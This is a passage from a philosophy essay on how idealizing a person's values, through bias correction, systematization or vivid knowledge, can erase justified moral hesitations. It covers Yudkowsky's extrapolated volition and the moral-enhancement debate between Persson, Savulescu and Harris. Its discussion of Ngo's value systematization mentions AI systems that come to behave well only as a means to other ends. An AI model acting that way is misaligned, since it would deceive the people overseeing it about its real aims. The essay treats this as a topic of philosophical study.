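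Hesitation is also better evidence if it would go away once the harm did. A manager who feels uneasy about dismissing an employee can imagine learning that the employee has already accepted a better job. If the unease vanishes, it was probably about the employee, but if it stays, the manager may just dread an awkward conversation. Disgust often stays after the harm is gone, as it did with the sterilized cockroach. Another test is to imagine a different victim. Ron's scruple would disappear if Tamara weren't Jewish, which shows that he wasn't objecting to killing itself.

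How the person came to feel as they do also matters. Huck's guilt came from what his neighbours had taught him about property, while his reluctance came from living alongside the man he was about to betray. The neighbours stood to gain from his believing them. First-hand experience of the people an act will affect tends to be the better source, although it can be one-sided. The mother of the sick child is right that he is frightened, but in pitying him she overlooks what will happen to him without a doctor. Her hesitation is evidence that calling the doctor will distress her child, and she still has to decide whether the treatment is worth that distress.

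How much a person can conclude from feeling no hesitation depends on how they would carry out the act. If the woman in the example feels none before doing something with her own hands, the chance that it is wrong falls from 10% to under 3%. But suppose that with paperwork she hesitates before only 10% of wrong acts and 5% of acceptable ones. If she feels no hesitation as she signs, the chance falls only to about 9.5%, so she would do better to picture carrying out the order herself.

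Fred's squeamishness does badly on most of these tests, since he would feel it about harmless blood and lose it if he switched to poison. But suppose he had been putting off the murder since he saw Steve teaching a small boy to swim, and the thought of poison now bothered him as much as that of a knife. He might tell himself he was going soft, and might have no argument to set against his list of grievances. He would still be responding to something about Steve that makes it wrong to kill him.

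## How could idealizing a person remove a hesitation that was right?

A reluctance like Fred's, which he can't back with an argument, is easy to lose. Idealizing a person usually means correcting their biases, resolving their contradictions, dropping the traits they disown and giving them a vivid grasp of the facts. These changes can remove flaws, but they can also remove a hesitation that was stopping the person from doing wrong, even if nobody has made a factual mistake or meant any harm.

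### When it counts as a bias

Ines, an engineer, has to decide whether to approve a dam. The reservoir would flood a village of 300 people where she once stayed for a month, and she keeps putting off her signature. She would have signed weeks ago if the village were one of the same size that she had never visited. People tend to care more about victims they know something about than about strangers who suffer the same harm, and psychologists usually class this tendency as a bias.

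An idealization that eliminates biases would make Ines treat the two villages alike. It could lower her concern for the people she knows to the level of her concern for strangers, and then she would sign. Or it could raise her concern for strangers, and then she would hesitate over both villages. Either change would make her consistent. A designer who has already decided that her hesitation is the bias will choose to lower her concern, and the dam will be built.

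Carlsmith asks what could count as a bias about values if there is no independent truth about what is valuable. A bias in judging distances is a tendency to get the actual distance wrong. If nothing independent of people's attitudes makes Ines's concern for the villagers too strong, then calling it biased only means that it differs from a standard somebody chose. Whether a month in the village distorted her judgement or informed it then depends on which standard was chosen.

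Ines's attitude to loss raises the same problem. Suppose she thinks it is twice as bad for one family to lose a home as it is good for another to gain one. Yudkowsky's AI would weigh the loss and the gain equally, but Ines may believe that taking people's homes is worse than failing to provide new ones. In that case, the AI would be overruling a moral view.

### When it conflicts with a simpler principle

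In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The new value has to be simple and preserve what the agent already cared about, just as a scientific theory has to be simple and fit the data. Ngo calls the second requirement conservatism. The clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for welfare. Ngo thinks it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

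Ngo mentions a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Suppose this person is Mara. She raises money for a charity that distributes mosquito nets, and she has always hated misleading donors. She may still feel reluctant to do it, but she now regards that reluctance as a habit left over from a cruder view.

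The change may go unnoticed at first, because Mara will keep telling the truth as long as it raises as much money as lying would. Ngo worries that AI systems could change in the same way and behave well only as a means to something else. A human example is a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning it.

One commenter objected that someone who values three things has no reason to replace them with a fourth that sums them up. That person could use the summary to save time and check now and then that it still served the original three. In the commenter's view, an ideal agent would never mistake the summary for the values it summarized, though people do.

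Ngo replied that unsystematic values are often too vague to check anything against. When two of Mara's rules conflict, she may have no way to choose between them, and she may not be sure what counts as a lie. This gives her a reason to want a clearer idea of honesty, but not necessarily the simplest one. Another commenter suggested that people can settle conflicts one at a time and add exceptions to their rules, much as chess players do when they become experts. For example, Mara could decide that she may lie to a burglar but not to a donor.

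Carlsmith asks the related question of why coherence should be able to eliminate other values at all. Coherence could be one of the many things a person wants, and the others could sometimes outweigh it. Ngo also points out that people feel a strong urge to systematize their morality but a weak one elsewhere. For example, they seldom feel any need to unify their tastes in food.

A person could also lose a hesitation because it never changes her decision. The first commenter suggested that an agent might delete a value that its other values always outweigh, since considering it wastes effort. The agent would keep any value that could sometimes change its decision, so the deletion would not affect what it did. But Mara can judge only from the cases she has met. If every lie so far has been small, her concern for the lives at stake has always outweighed her unease. If she discards the unease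 for that reason, she won't have it when a colleague asks her to conceal that a batch of nets is poisonous.

### When the person disowns it

Tomas, a bailiff, feels sick when he removes furniture from a home with small children in it. He thinks of this as softness and envies colleagues who don't feel it. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would ask him whether he wanted the feeling to count, and he would say no. This rule lets a man who is ashamed of his hatred leave it out, but it would also have let Huckleberry Finn leave out the loyalty that kept him from betraying Jim.

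The question comes before the extrapolation, which makes things worse. If the present Tomas answers it, the version of him who knows least about himself decides which feelings his better-informed self will have.

A wish about one's desires is still a desire, and Carlsmith asks why it should take priority over other desires. The usual answer is that such wishes express what a person really stands for, but Tomas may have picked up his contempt for softness from his employers, who need tough bailiffs, while his pity comes from seeing the children.

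### When vivid knowledge overwhelms it

In an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, an honest official would start taking bribes if he thought vividly enough about what the money could buy. He would learn nothing new by doing this, but he stays honest partly by not dwelling on what he already knows. Sidgwick wanted his idealized judge to have a forecast that was "emotional as well as intellectual", so that judge would have to dwell on everything, including what the bribes could buy.

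An idealizer can reply that the official should picture the victims just as vividly, but this may not preserve his hesitation. Suppose someone offers him $200,000 to approve a school roof that has a 1 in 200 chance of collapsing. He can easily picture the house he would buy, but to weigh the risk properly, he would have to imagine 199 futures in which the roof holds and one in which children die, and somehow feel all of them in proportion. He will refuse if the dead children fill his mind, but he may take the money if he mostly feels the 199 harmless futures. Vividness improved Denny, who had to choose between a piano and several strangers' lives, because he had never properly imagined the lives. It may make the official worse, because he has never properly imagined the house, and doing so would make the money more tempting.

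Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her ideal self has to know everything, it presumably has to know the novel. Once converted, she would say it had opened her eyes, but her present self might call it brainwashing. A theorist could count only the judgments she makes when calm, but Carlsmith asks why those should count for more than heated ones. Calm would probably help Gibbard's official, but it might dull the pity that troubles Tomas.

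### When values that usually agree come apart

People with strong arms usually have strong grips, so we can call them strong without saying which we mean. Still, the person with the strongest arm in a large crowd probably doesn't have the strongest grip. Moral values that usually go together can also diverge at the extremes, perhaps much further than arm and grip strength do.

Priya, a teacher, wants her pupils to be happy, to learn, and to have some say in their own lives. In an ordinary classroom these mostly go together, because pupils who are learning tend to be happier and to choose sensibly. Suppose an AI studies years of her decisions and finds that it could have predicted 98% of them from her concern for happiness alone. It concludes that she cares only about happiness, and it treats the other 2% as noise.

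Then someone invents a device that makes children perfectly content whatever they are doing. The real Priya is uneasy about it because the children would stop learning and have no reason to choose anything. The AI's improved Priya approves of it at once. The AI had found no reason in the record of ordinary cases to keep the other two values, which would have mattered only in a case like this. Enhancement makes such cases more common because a more capable person has more options, including some that nobody has had before.

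The real Priya's unease is not fully reliable here either. She learned it in ordinary classrooms, and part of it may be discomfort with anything unfamiliar.

### Counting the cost

Losing a hesitation has both benefits and drawbacks, which an invented example shows how to compare. The director of a fund considers 100 projects, 80 good and 20 harmful. If she judged them by argument alone, she would approve 72 of the good projects (90%) and 10 of the harmful ones (50%). But she also hesitates over 20% of the good projects and 70% of the harmful ones, and she rejects any project she hesitates over.

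Suppose her hesitations are independent of her arguments, so that the same percentages hold among the projects she has approved by argument. On average she will then go ahead with 57.6 of the 72 good projects (80%) and 3 of the 10 harmful ones (30%). If she stops hesitating, she will go ahead with 14.4 more good projects and 7 more harmful ones.

If each good project does one unit of good and each harmful project does *h* units of harm, dropping the hesitation changes the net good by 14.4 − 7*h*. The break-even harm is therefore *h* = 14.4 ÷ 7, or about 2.06. If a typical harmful project does more than about twice as much harm as a good project does good, she is better off hesitating.

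Enhancement could change this in either direction. It might make her a better judge of harm, so that she approves only 20% of the harmful projects by argument. Or it might just make her better at finding persuasive arguments, so that she approves 95% of the good projects and 80% of the harmful ones.

| The director's reasoning | Approved by argument | Added if she stops hesitating | Break-even harm |
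|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 72 good, 10 harmful | 14.4 good, 7 harmful | 14.4 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.06 |
| Better at judging harm | 72 good, 4 harmful | 14.4 good, 2.8 harmful | 14.4 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 5.14 |
| Better at finding persuasive arguments | 76 good, 16 harmful | 15.2 good, 11.2 harmful | 15.2 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 1.36 |

Suppose each harmful project does 4 units of harm. A director who has become a better judge should then stop hesitating, but one who has only become more persuasive needs her hesitation more than before. The two changes might feel the same, because either would make a director find her own arguments more convincing.

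An enhancement can also hide the harm done by losing a hesitation. Suppose each harmful project does 10 units of harm. The original director, who hesitates, achieves a net benefit of 57.6 − 30 = 27.6 units. If she becomes a better judge of harm but loses her hesitation, she achieves 72 − 40 = 32, so anyone comparing her with her old self would call the change a success. But if she had improved her judgement and kept her hesitation, she would have achieved 57.6 − 12 = 45.6.

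These results depend on the assumption that the director's hesitation is independent of her arguments. She hesitates over 14 of the 20 harmful projects. If those 14 include all 10 that she would have rejected by argument anyway, her hesitation stops only 4 that she would otherwise have approved, and the break-even harm rises to 3.6. This could happen if her unease came from half-noticing the same faults she finds by argument. If the 14 instead include all 10 that she approved by argument, the break-even harm falls to 1.44. Her hesitation would be most valuable in that case, because she would be responding to something her arguments left out, as Ines may have done after her month in the village.

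The enhancement itself can also make independence fail. An argument persuasive enough to win the director's approval may also remove her unease. Suppose that, after she becomes more persuasive, she hesitates over only 20% of the harmful projects she approves by argument, but over the good ones as often as before. She then goes ahead with 12.8 harmful projects, compared with 3 before the enhancement. Dropping her remaining hesitation would add only 3.2 more, so that step alone would seem to do little harm.

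### The "Yuck" reply

Yudkowsky anticipated part of the worry. People imagine a horrible result of extrapolation and recoil from it. He answered that the extrapolation would include whatever makes them think, "Yuck, I don't want that to happen." Someone who thinks other people are too rotten to extrapolate is comparing them with something better. That idea of something better also came from a human mind, so an AI should look for it there.

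Yudkowsky used the same argument against programmers who want to help by having the AI extrapolate compassion but not hatred. They used their own judgement to decide that compassion was better, and he wanted the AI to extrapolate people's ability to make that judgement. He also wanted the AI to look ahead for results that would horrify people: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

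Yudkowsky lets a changed self's opinion count only if the person wants the change. This condition protects Gibbard's official well. If the AI showed him a future in which he pocketed the money and approved the roof, he would be appalled, and he doesn't want to become a man who wouldn't be. But the condition helps only if the AI treats vivid imagining as a change that he can refuse. If the AI treats it as simply knowing more, he may get no say.

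Ines also gets some protection, because her recoil from the flooded village would count and no programmer could remove it beforehand as a bias. But if she has read about the bias and learned to discount her recoil, the AI will find that she says "Yuck" and then tells it to ignore that reaction.

Mara would recoil if the AI showed her a film of her future self lying cheerfully to donors. But if the AI extrapolates in small steps and checks each version of her against the one before, it may never find an objection, since each Mara accepts slightly bigger lies than the last. The final Mara won't object either when she looks back. To catch the change, the AI would have to show the final Mara to the original one.

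The reply doesn't work for Tomas. His "Yuck" is the feeling he has disowned, so the rule that leaves out unwanted traits excludes it before the AI looks at any outcome. He might still recoil from the man he would become, for example if he saw himself joking as he carried out a cot. But if that recoil is also pity, he has already told the AI to ignore it.

Priya may say "Yuck" to every option, because she dislikes the thought of contented pupils who learn nothing and of withholding the device from miserable children. Her volition is then muddled, in Yudkowsky's sense, and the AI should leave the matter open, which is a good result if the decision can wait.

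Yudkowsky didn't think an AI should defer to every "Yuck." He thought that if the people of 1800 could see the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He expected that something about humanity's future would horrify us too, however well things went. So an AI that takes horror into account still needs some way to tell justified horror, like the official's at taking a bribe, from mistaken horror, like the abolitionists' at interracial marriage.

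### Enoch's watch

It is easier to tell right reactions from wrong ones if something other than people's reactions makes them right or wrong. Many theorists who idealize people deny that anything does, at least where a person's own good is concerned. On their view, called subjectivism, a person's desires make things good for them, rather than helping us discover what is already good. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks these theorists why they idealize. Sobel (2009) sets out Enoch's challenge and tries to meet it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*.

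Enoch compares idealizing a person to improving a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery and a clean mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what your watch reads. But if the time were whatever your watch read, you would have no such reason to improve it, because it would always be correct. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, it is unclear why anyone should consult idealized desires instead of the ones they have.

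Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but those often give absurd results. Idealized desires give more plausible results, but the obvious reason for using them is that they track a truth that doesn't depend on desire, and subjectivists have given up the idea of such a truth. They can't justify idealizing just by pointing out that it gives the right answers, since many possible theories could do that. Enoch allows that his argument doesn't defeat theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

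Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't a desire for that thing as it is. Suppose you want to marry your high-school sweetheart but don't know that you are badly matched. You want the marriage in one sense, but in another you want the marriage you imagine, which you wouldn't get. Accurate information makes the desire more truly a desire for its object, and subjectivists can value that without believing in any independent truth about what is good.

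Sobel compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The tasters clean their palates, vary the order of the flavours and avoid brushing their teeth just beforehand. These steps are meant only to give the tasters an accurate idea of what each flavour is like, so the organizers needn't know in advance which flavour ought to win.

Sobel's kind of improvement would rightly remove some hesitations. If someone is uneasy about a vaccine because they mistakenly think it contains mercury, their unease isn't about the actual vaccine. But Sobel says this rationale supports an idealization only to the extent that the idealization gives an accurate picture of the options. The rationale therefore doesn't justify removing Ines's concern for people she knows once she has the facts, simplifying Mara's values or making Tomas tougher. Those changes need not give anyone a more accurate picture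 of anything, and Tomas already has an excellent picture of what eviction is like.

It also doesn't settle whether a reaction is part of the tasting or interferes with it. Everyone knows that toothpaste isn't an ingredient of the ice cream, but it is much less clear whether Priya's unease is part of an accurate view of the device or interferes with one.

Gibbard's official is a harder case for Sobel, because the official does learn more about what the bribe could buy when he imagines it vividly. But Sobel's account, like Railton's, covers only a person's own good, so it is consistent with the bribe being good for the official and still wrong to take.

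Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that both sides overlook the different roles idealization can play. In his view, subjectivism does require idealization, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Defenders of idealization can also point to colour. Even if being red only means looking red to people, we judge a coat's colour in daylight, not under an orange street lamp. But while people mostly agree on daylight for judging colour, they don't agree on the conditions for judging a hesitation.

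### A Joe the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith illustrates that disagreement by taking full information literally. Nobody could know everything with a human brain, so he imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain as big as a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him a favourite world, filled with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines that are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but thinks the short answer is that it isn't conscious.

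Carlsmith imagines choosing between creating a world that galaxy Joe, his idealized self, favors and creating one full of happy puppies. He is drawn to the puppies, but hesitates when galaxy Joe solemnly tells him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. If Carlsmith went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, he would agree with him. But he would also agree if the process had ruined his judgement without his noticing, so he can't use that agreement to tell whether his judgement had been improved or ruined.

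To settle the question, Carlsmith would need to know which procedures idealize a person and which only change them. He considers three possible sources of an answer.

Full information about the world has a special appeal because a person who has it can't put off a decision in the hope of learning more. But if Carlsmith could never learn from the facts what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them may not help. The order in which he learns them could also matter. And if full information is what gives an improved self its authority, the same reasoning should apply to a dog, yet few people would let a vastly more intelligent descendant of their dog decide whether the dog should be put down.

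The procedure for idealizing a person could also be chosen according to their present attitudes, including their opinions about how to reflect. But these opinions may conflict, as their other opinions do, and it would be impossible to correct them. Someone might sincerely prefer a procedure that excludes uncomfortable facts from the start, and the theorist would have to accept the result.

Choosing an idealization procedure by appeal to the person's idealized attitudes is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. Requiring the person it produces to approve of the procedure doesn't help, because a brainwashed person can approve of the brainwashing. There is also no clear point at which to stop adding checks. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking about every step for a thousand years, and wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion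 years.

Carlsmith treats his possible selves as advisors who have no final authority over him. The one he trusts most is a ghost who can go anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He becomes less confident in the ghosts' values as he imagines them building civilizations and growing stranger. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow that ideal self.

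### When losing a hesitation is a mistake

Idealizers who reject any independent standard can still say that losing a hesitation is sometimes a mistake, most clearly when it results from a false belief. If the improved Ines signs because she thinks the villagers will receive new houses, but there is no money for houses, signing is a mistake by her own values.

Idealizers can also compare procedures. Suppose an AI improves Gibbard's official in 20 reasonable ways, varying the order in which he learns things and how vividly he imagines them, and he stays honest in 19. The corrupt version then looks like an accident of one procedure. Carlsmith thinks this limited kind of agreement is plausible. He thinks, for example, that few of his possible selves would end up devoted to eating bricks. But if the official stayed honest in only 10 of the 20, comparing them would not show which half was mistaken.

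How someone loses a hesitation can also matter. If Tomas's colleagues could have talked him out of any feeling, including his love for his children, their success doesn't show whether his pity was mistaken. Carlsmith attributes this test to Carl Shulman but doubts that it is enough. People also grow attached to whatever town they are born in, and few think this is a reason to stop caring about it.

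Finally, idealizers can let the present person refuse a change. This protects the official and Mara, who would be horrified by what they might become, but it doesn't protect Tomas, who is looking forward to changing.

Idealizers also have a good reason not to protect every hesitation. Suppose a white father in the 1950s believes that the races are equal but balks when his daughter gets engaged to a black man. His reaction conflicts with his own principle, he is ashamed of it, and a psychologist would call it a prejudice. It might disappear after a few evenings with his future son-in-law. He should lose it, and he could lose it in the same ways that Ines, Mara, Tomas or the official might lose theirs. A procedure that kept every hesitation people can't defend would also keep his.

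If the father keeps his hesitation, the couple can fairly complain that he is treating them badly for no reason, whereas Mara's donors can fairly complain that she is deceiving them if she loses hers. An idealizer who thinks that only a person's own improved attitudes count can use this difference only if the improved person still cares about such complaints. If Mara has reasoned her way out of caring what her donors think, her improved self will find nothing wrong, even though she is still taking their money under false pretences.

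## Is it dangerous to enhance intelligence without enhancing character?

Mara can cheat only the people who give to her charity, but a virologist who had reasoned her way out of caring about other people's lives could kill a great many people, and more if she were more capable. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that such people are a reason against cognitive enhancement (any improvement in memory, mental speed, knowledge or reasoning) unless it comes with moral enhancement. They were thinking mainly of drugs, implants and genetic changes.

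### Five claims and a calculation

The argument consists of five claims, which Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes before attacking them:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, gives small groups and even individuals the means to harm millions.
3. In a population as large as ours, a few people are bound to want to use those means, unless humanity becomes far more moral.
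4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals on that scale, and probably nobody will be able to soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the damage until someone finds and applies effective moral enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu added that safe and effective moral enhancement, if anyone ever develops it, should be compulsory.

The third claim can hold even if few people are wicked. Suppose *N* people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance *r* of using them in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

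| People with the means | Each person's yearly risk | Chance of a catastrophe that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 million | about 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | about 0.1% |

The second row has more people than the first, but none of them is any worse. If moral enhancement halved everyone's risk, as in the third row, a catastrophe would still be likely within a few years. For a million people to pose no more risk than a thousand did, moral enhancement would have to make each person a thousand times safer. A perfect treatment that reached 99% of the million would leave 10,000 people untreated and a yearly risk of about 1%, which helps explain why Persson and Savulescu wanted to treat everyone.

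These figures assume that attacks are independent, but one attack might inspire others or frighten governments into locking the materials away.

### Killing, saving and defending

Harris called the first claim absurd. Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within minutes, and said that people can almost never save so many so quickly. Harris answered with Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who jumped on a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board in December 2009. He added that governments can vote for famine relief in a few minutes and that vaccination eradicated smallpox.

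Persson and Savulescu replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that opportunities like Schuringa's are rare. Most people who drive could kill several pedestrians on any day, but few ever get the chance to save as many, because other people have to be in danger first and the rescuer has to be in a position to help. Someone in a rich country can save hundreds of lives by donating to charity, but only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built good charities. The final smallpox vaccination campaign took ten years and had to cover every country, whereas someone could start an epidemic much faster.

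Persson and Savulescu also argued that killing a person does more harm than saving one does good. A killer takes away everything good in the rest of the victim's life, while a rescuer removes only one of the countless things that could end a life and so can't take credit for all the good years that follow. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. The extreme case is Ultimate Harm, their term for making worthwhile life impossible forever. Harris had said that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as fast by killing him. But killing him removes only that threat, and another madman or an asteroid could still destroy the world.

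Persson and Savulescu are right that people have more opportunities to kill than to save. But the risk also depends on how many attempts fail, so Harris's examples matter. If defences stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the million people in the second row would pose a yearly risk of only 0.1%. Cognitive enhancement could help people develop vaccines and detectors as well as weapons. Neither side shows whether defences or weapons would improve faster, and the answer could differ from one weapon to another.

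Harris also favoured enhancing intelligence because moral enhancement would do little to prevent disasters caused by incompetence, whereas making people cleverer might. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that in a connected world, someone merely incompetent could cause a disaster. Persson and Savulescu agreed that incompetence is dangerous, but they had claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger of disaster, not that it is sufficient.

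### Freedom to fall

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris takes this to mean that people can't be good unless they could have been bad, since there is no virtue in doing what you have to do. If a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, people would no longer be choosing the good.

Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement wouldn't take away freedom whether or not earlier causes fully determine our choices. If they do and we are free anyway, a treatment that made us do what we think right more often would leave us just as free. If freedom requires choices that nothing fully determines, no treatment could fully determine them. They add that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people today. Many decent people find it psychologically impossible to torture a child, and nobody thinks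 this makes them less free.

The second half of this answer is too quick, because a treatment could leave people with some undetermined choices but fewer than before. The comparison with decent people is more convincing. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* also argues against Harris that Milton's line means at most that people have the capacity to be moral, and that they could still benefit from help because temptation often keeps them from using it.

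An intervention can also stop people from doing wrong without improving them. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that someone who loses only the freedom to act might keep all their immoral motives. This wouldn't count as moral enhancement under the philosopher Tom Douglas's definition, which requires better motives.

The best-known example is the God Machine, an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds, and they never notice. Harris objected that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, replied that people could still learn from theft and tax evasion, and that what a murderer might learn isn't worth a victim's life. They offer the machine as a thought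 experiment about freedom and don't expect anyone to build it.

Under the God Machine, Fred would never kill Steve but would go on hating him. He would keep changing his mind at the last moment without knowing why, and if the machine broke down, nothing in his character would stop him from killing Steve.

### Would better reasoning be enough?

Harris thinks that education and knowledge are the only proven forms of moral enhancement so far. Douglas proposed weakening emotions that interfere with morality, such as an aversion to certain racial groups. Harris thinks racism usually rests on false beliefs and reckless generalization, which people can correct by learning and reasoning. He doubts that it is a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. Over the past century, education, public disapproval and the law have greatly reduced racism without drugs.

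Harris also worries that a drug would be too crude. The philosopher Peter Strawson argued that strong hostile reactions are part of how we value other people. Harris asks whether anyone could have proper moral feelings without a strong aversion to, say, the torturer of a loved one. A drug that weakened a racist's aversions might also weaken this morally important one.

Persson and Savulescu accept that reasoning can reduce racism, but they think xenophobic reactions often survive it. They suspect that much anti-racism is a façade, and cite the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Their main answer to Harris is weakness of will, which he admits is common. Someone who knows what is right and doesn't do it needs stronger motives, and it is unclear how a better memory or a quicker mind would supply them. They accept that a treatment would need some precision. For example,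 anger can make an offender change his ways, but only if a sense of justice keeps it in proportion and directs it at the right person.

The evidence on ordinary people partly supports both sides. Ethics professors seem to behave no better than their colleagues, as we would expect if knowledge were not enough to make people behave well. But students who took a class on the ethics of meat bought less of it, which suggests that teaching can change behavior without drugs.

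In a later book, *How to Be Good*, Harris wrote that someone who feels too little sympathy for the world's poor may need help, but the problem isn't a moral one. In his view, it is enough to know what is right and that one ought to do it, and people who fail to act on that knowledge need to stiffen their sinews and summon up their blood. Persson and Savulescu replied that these metaphors describe motivation, which is what they want to improve. They also rejected the idea that more sympathy would bypass reasoning. By enhanced sympathy they mean feeling more when there is a reason to, such as somebody's suffering, so a drug that clouded people's view of the suffering wouldn't enhance sympathy.

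By then the two sides had moved closer, and Harris wrote that he had no antipathy to moral enhancement as such. Others still doubt that the label "moral enhancement" fits any drug. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects that calling a pleasant change in someone's behaviour "moral" assumes a disputed view of what acting morally involves, and by that standard alcohol and ecstasy can be moral enhancers too.

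### The cost of waiting

If people delayed cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready, they could wait a very long time. Harris points out that disease would keep killing people in the meantime, including some whom faster science could have saved.

In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Fenton added that the policy seems to defeat itself. Making people more altruistic with drugs or genes will take a lot more science, and cognitive enhancement is one way to get it. Faster research puts humanity in danger because a few people may misuse the results, but without it humanity will never develop the moral enhancement that is supposed to save it.

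Fenton also rejects a comparison from the 2008 paper. Persson and Savulescu said it would be almost crazy to enter a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little. They thought scientific progress was a similar gamble, because our quality of life is already high and can rise only slightly. Fenton answers that a great many people live with disease, disability or failing crops and have much more to gain. Forgoing progress is also risky, since climate change, for example, may threaten human survival unless cleverer scientists find a way to reverse it. If refusing a lottery ticket also carried a 1% chance of losing everything, buying one would no longer be crazy.

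Persson and Savulescu answered that they had called scientific progress worse in only one respect and had left open whether it was worse overall. In *The turn for ultimate harm*, their 2011 reply to Fenton, they went further and speculated that technology has been for the worse overall since around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the means of causing Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. Even so, they said it would be incoherent for them to oppose research that might lead to moral enhancement. They want to enhance both intelligence and morals, with some of the research aimed at morals.

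This position is more defensible than the one their critics attacked, but the 2008 paper gave the critics grounds for their reading. It called the added risk unacceptable and said that eliminating it would take a moral enhancement "which extends to all of us". Anyone who believed that would have good reason to delay cognitive enhancement.

### Can the mind improve without the character?

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, challenge the assumption, shared by everyone in this exchange, that a person can become cleverer without becoming better. They hold that something counts as a cognitive enhancement because it aims at cognitive flourishing, which is more than accumulating knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorizes so many sports statistics that his friendships collapse and he can't make everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but his mind isn't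 flourishing, because he has no idea how to live.

Derek lacks wisdom, which many philosophers regard as the highest cognitive good. Nearly everyone who writes about wisdom thinks that a wicked person can't have it. If that is true, anyone who aims to perfect a person's mind must also aim to make them less wicked, and full cognitive enhancement is less dangerous than Persson and Savulescu fear.

Carter and Gordon argue, conversely, that a treatment that improved people's emotions would have to improve some of their judgements too. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which involve feelings such as gratitude, anger and guilt. Nussbaum and others hold that such feelings are judgements, or at least include them. On this view, being angry with someone is partly judging that they have wronged you.

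The argument about emotions is more successful than the one about wisdom. Persson and Savulescu have since made much the same point, insisting that sympathy responds to reasons and that moral action requires sound judgement as well as motivation. The argument about wisdom mainly shows that we can define "cognitive enhancement" to exclude clever villains. A drug that doubled Fred's memory and mental speed might not count as full cognitive enhancement on this definition, but it would still help him plan a murder.

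Carter and Gordon don't claim that making people cleverer always makes them better, and their practical advice doesn't depend on the definition. They suggest that instead of sorting enhancements into moral and cognitive ones, we ask which trait each one changes, how well it works, whether it will lead people to treat one another better or worse, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely.

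### Enhancing a few researchers first

In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese agree with Persson and Savulescu about the danger, but think their proposal would delay both kinds of enhancement. They suggest two stages instead. At first, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would receive the new cognitive enhancements. Once they had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could take it. Both kinds would be voluntary, but the public could have cognitive enhancement only after volunteering for the moral kind.

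They reply to four objections:

- One of the researchers might be evil. Gordon and Ragonese answer that people who want to destroy humanity are very rare in a small, carefully chosen group, and that psychological screening would make them rarer. The screening would look for people with seriously dangerous traits, not for ordinary moral failings.
- The enhancements might leak to the public. They concede this, but think that going without moral enhancement is riskier.
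- Scientific discoveries come from teams more than from brilliant individuals. They answer that better memory and concentration help people work together as well as alone.
- The enhanced might gain power over everyone else. They reply that few people would be enhanced at the first stage, and that any volunteer could be at the second.

By the earlier calculation, if 1,000 researchers each posed a yearly risk of one in a million, and screening cut that risk tenfold, their combined risk would be about 0.01% a year. If the enhancement then leaked to 100,000 unscreened people, the combined risk would rise to about 9.5% a year. So the plan's safety depends more on preventing leaks than on choosing the researchers well.

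Requiring moral enhancement at the second stage would also divide people by their attitude to their own flaws. Someone ashamed of his temper would gladly accept the treatment. Someone proud of his cruelty might refuse it and stay as he is, or accept it for the sake of the intelligence and become kinder than he intended. He might also look for a black market that offers the intelligence enhancement without the moral one.

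### A population that chooses its own motives

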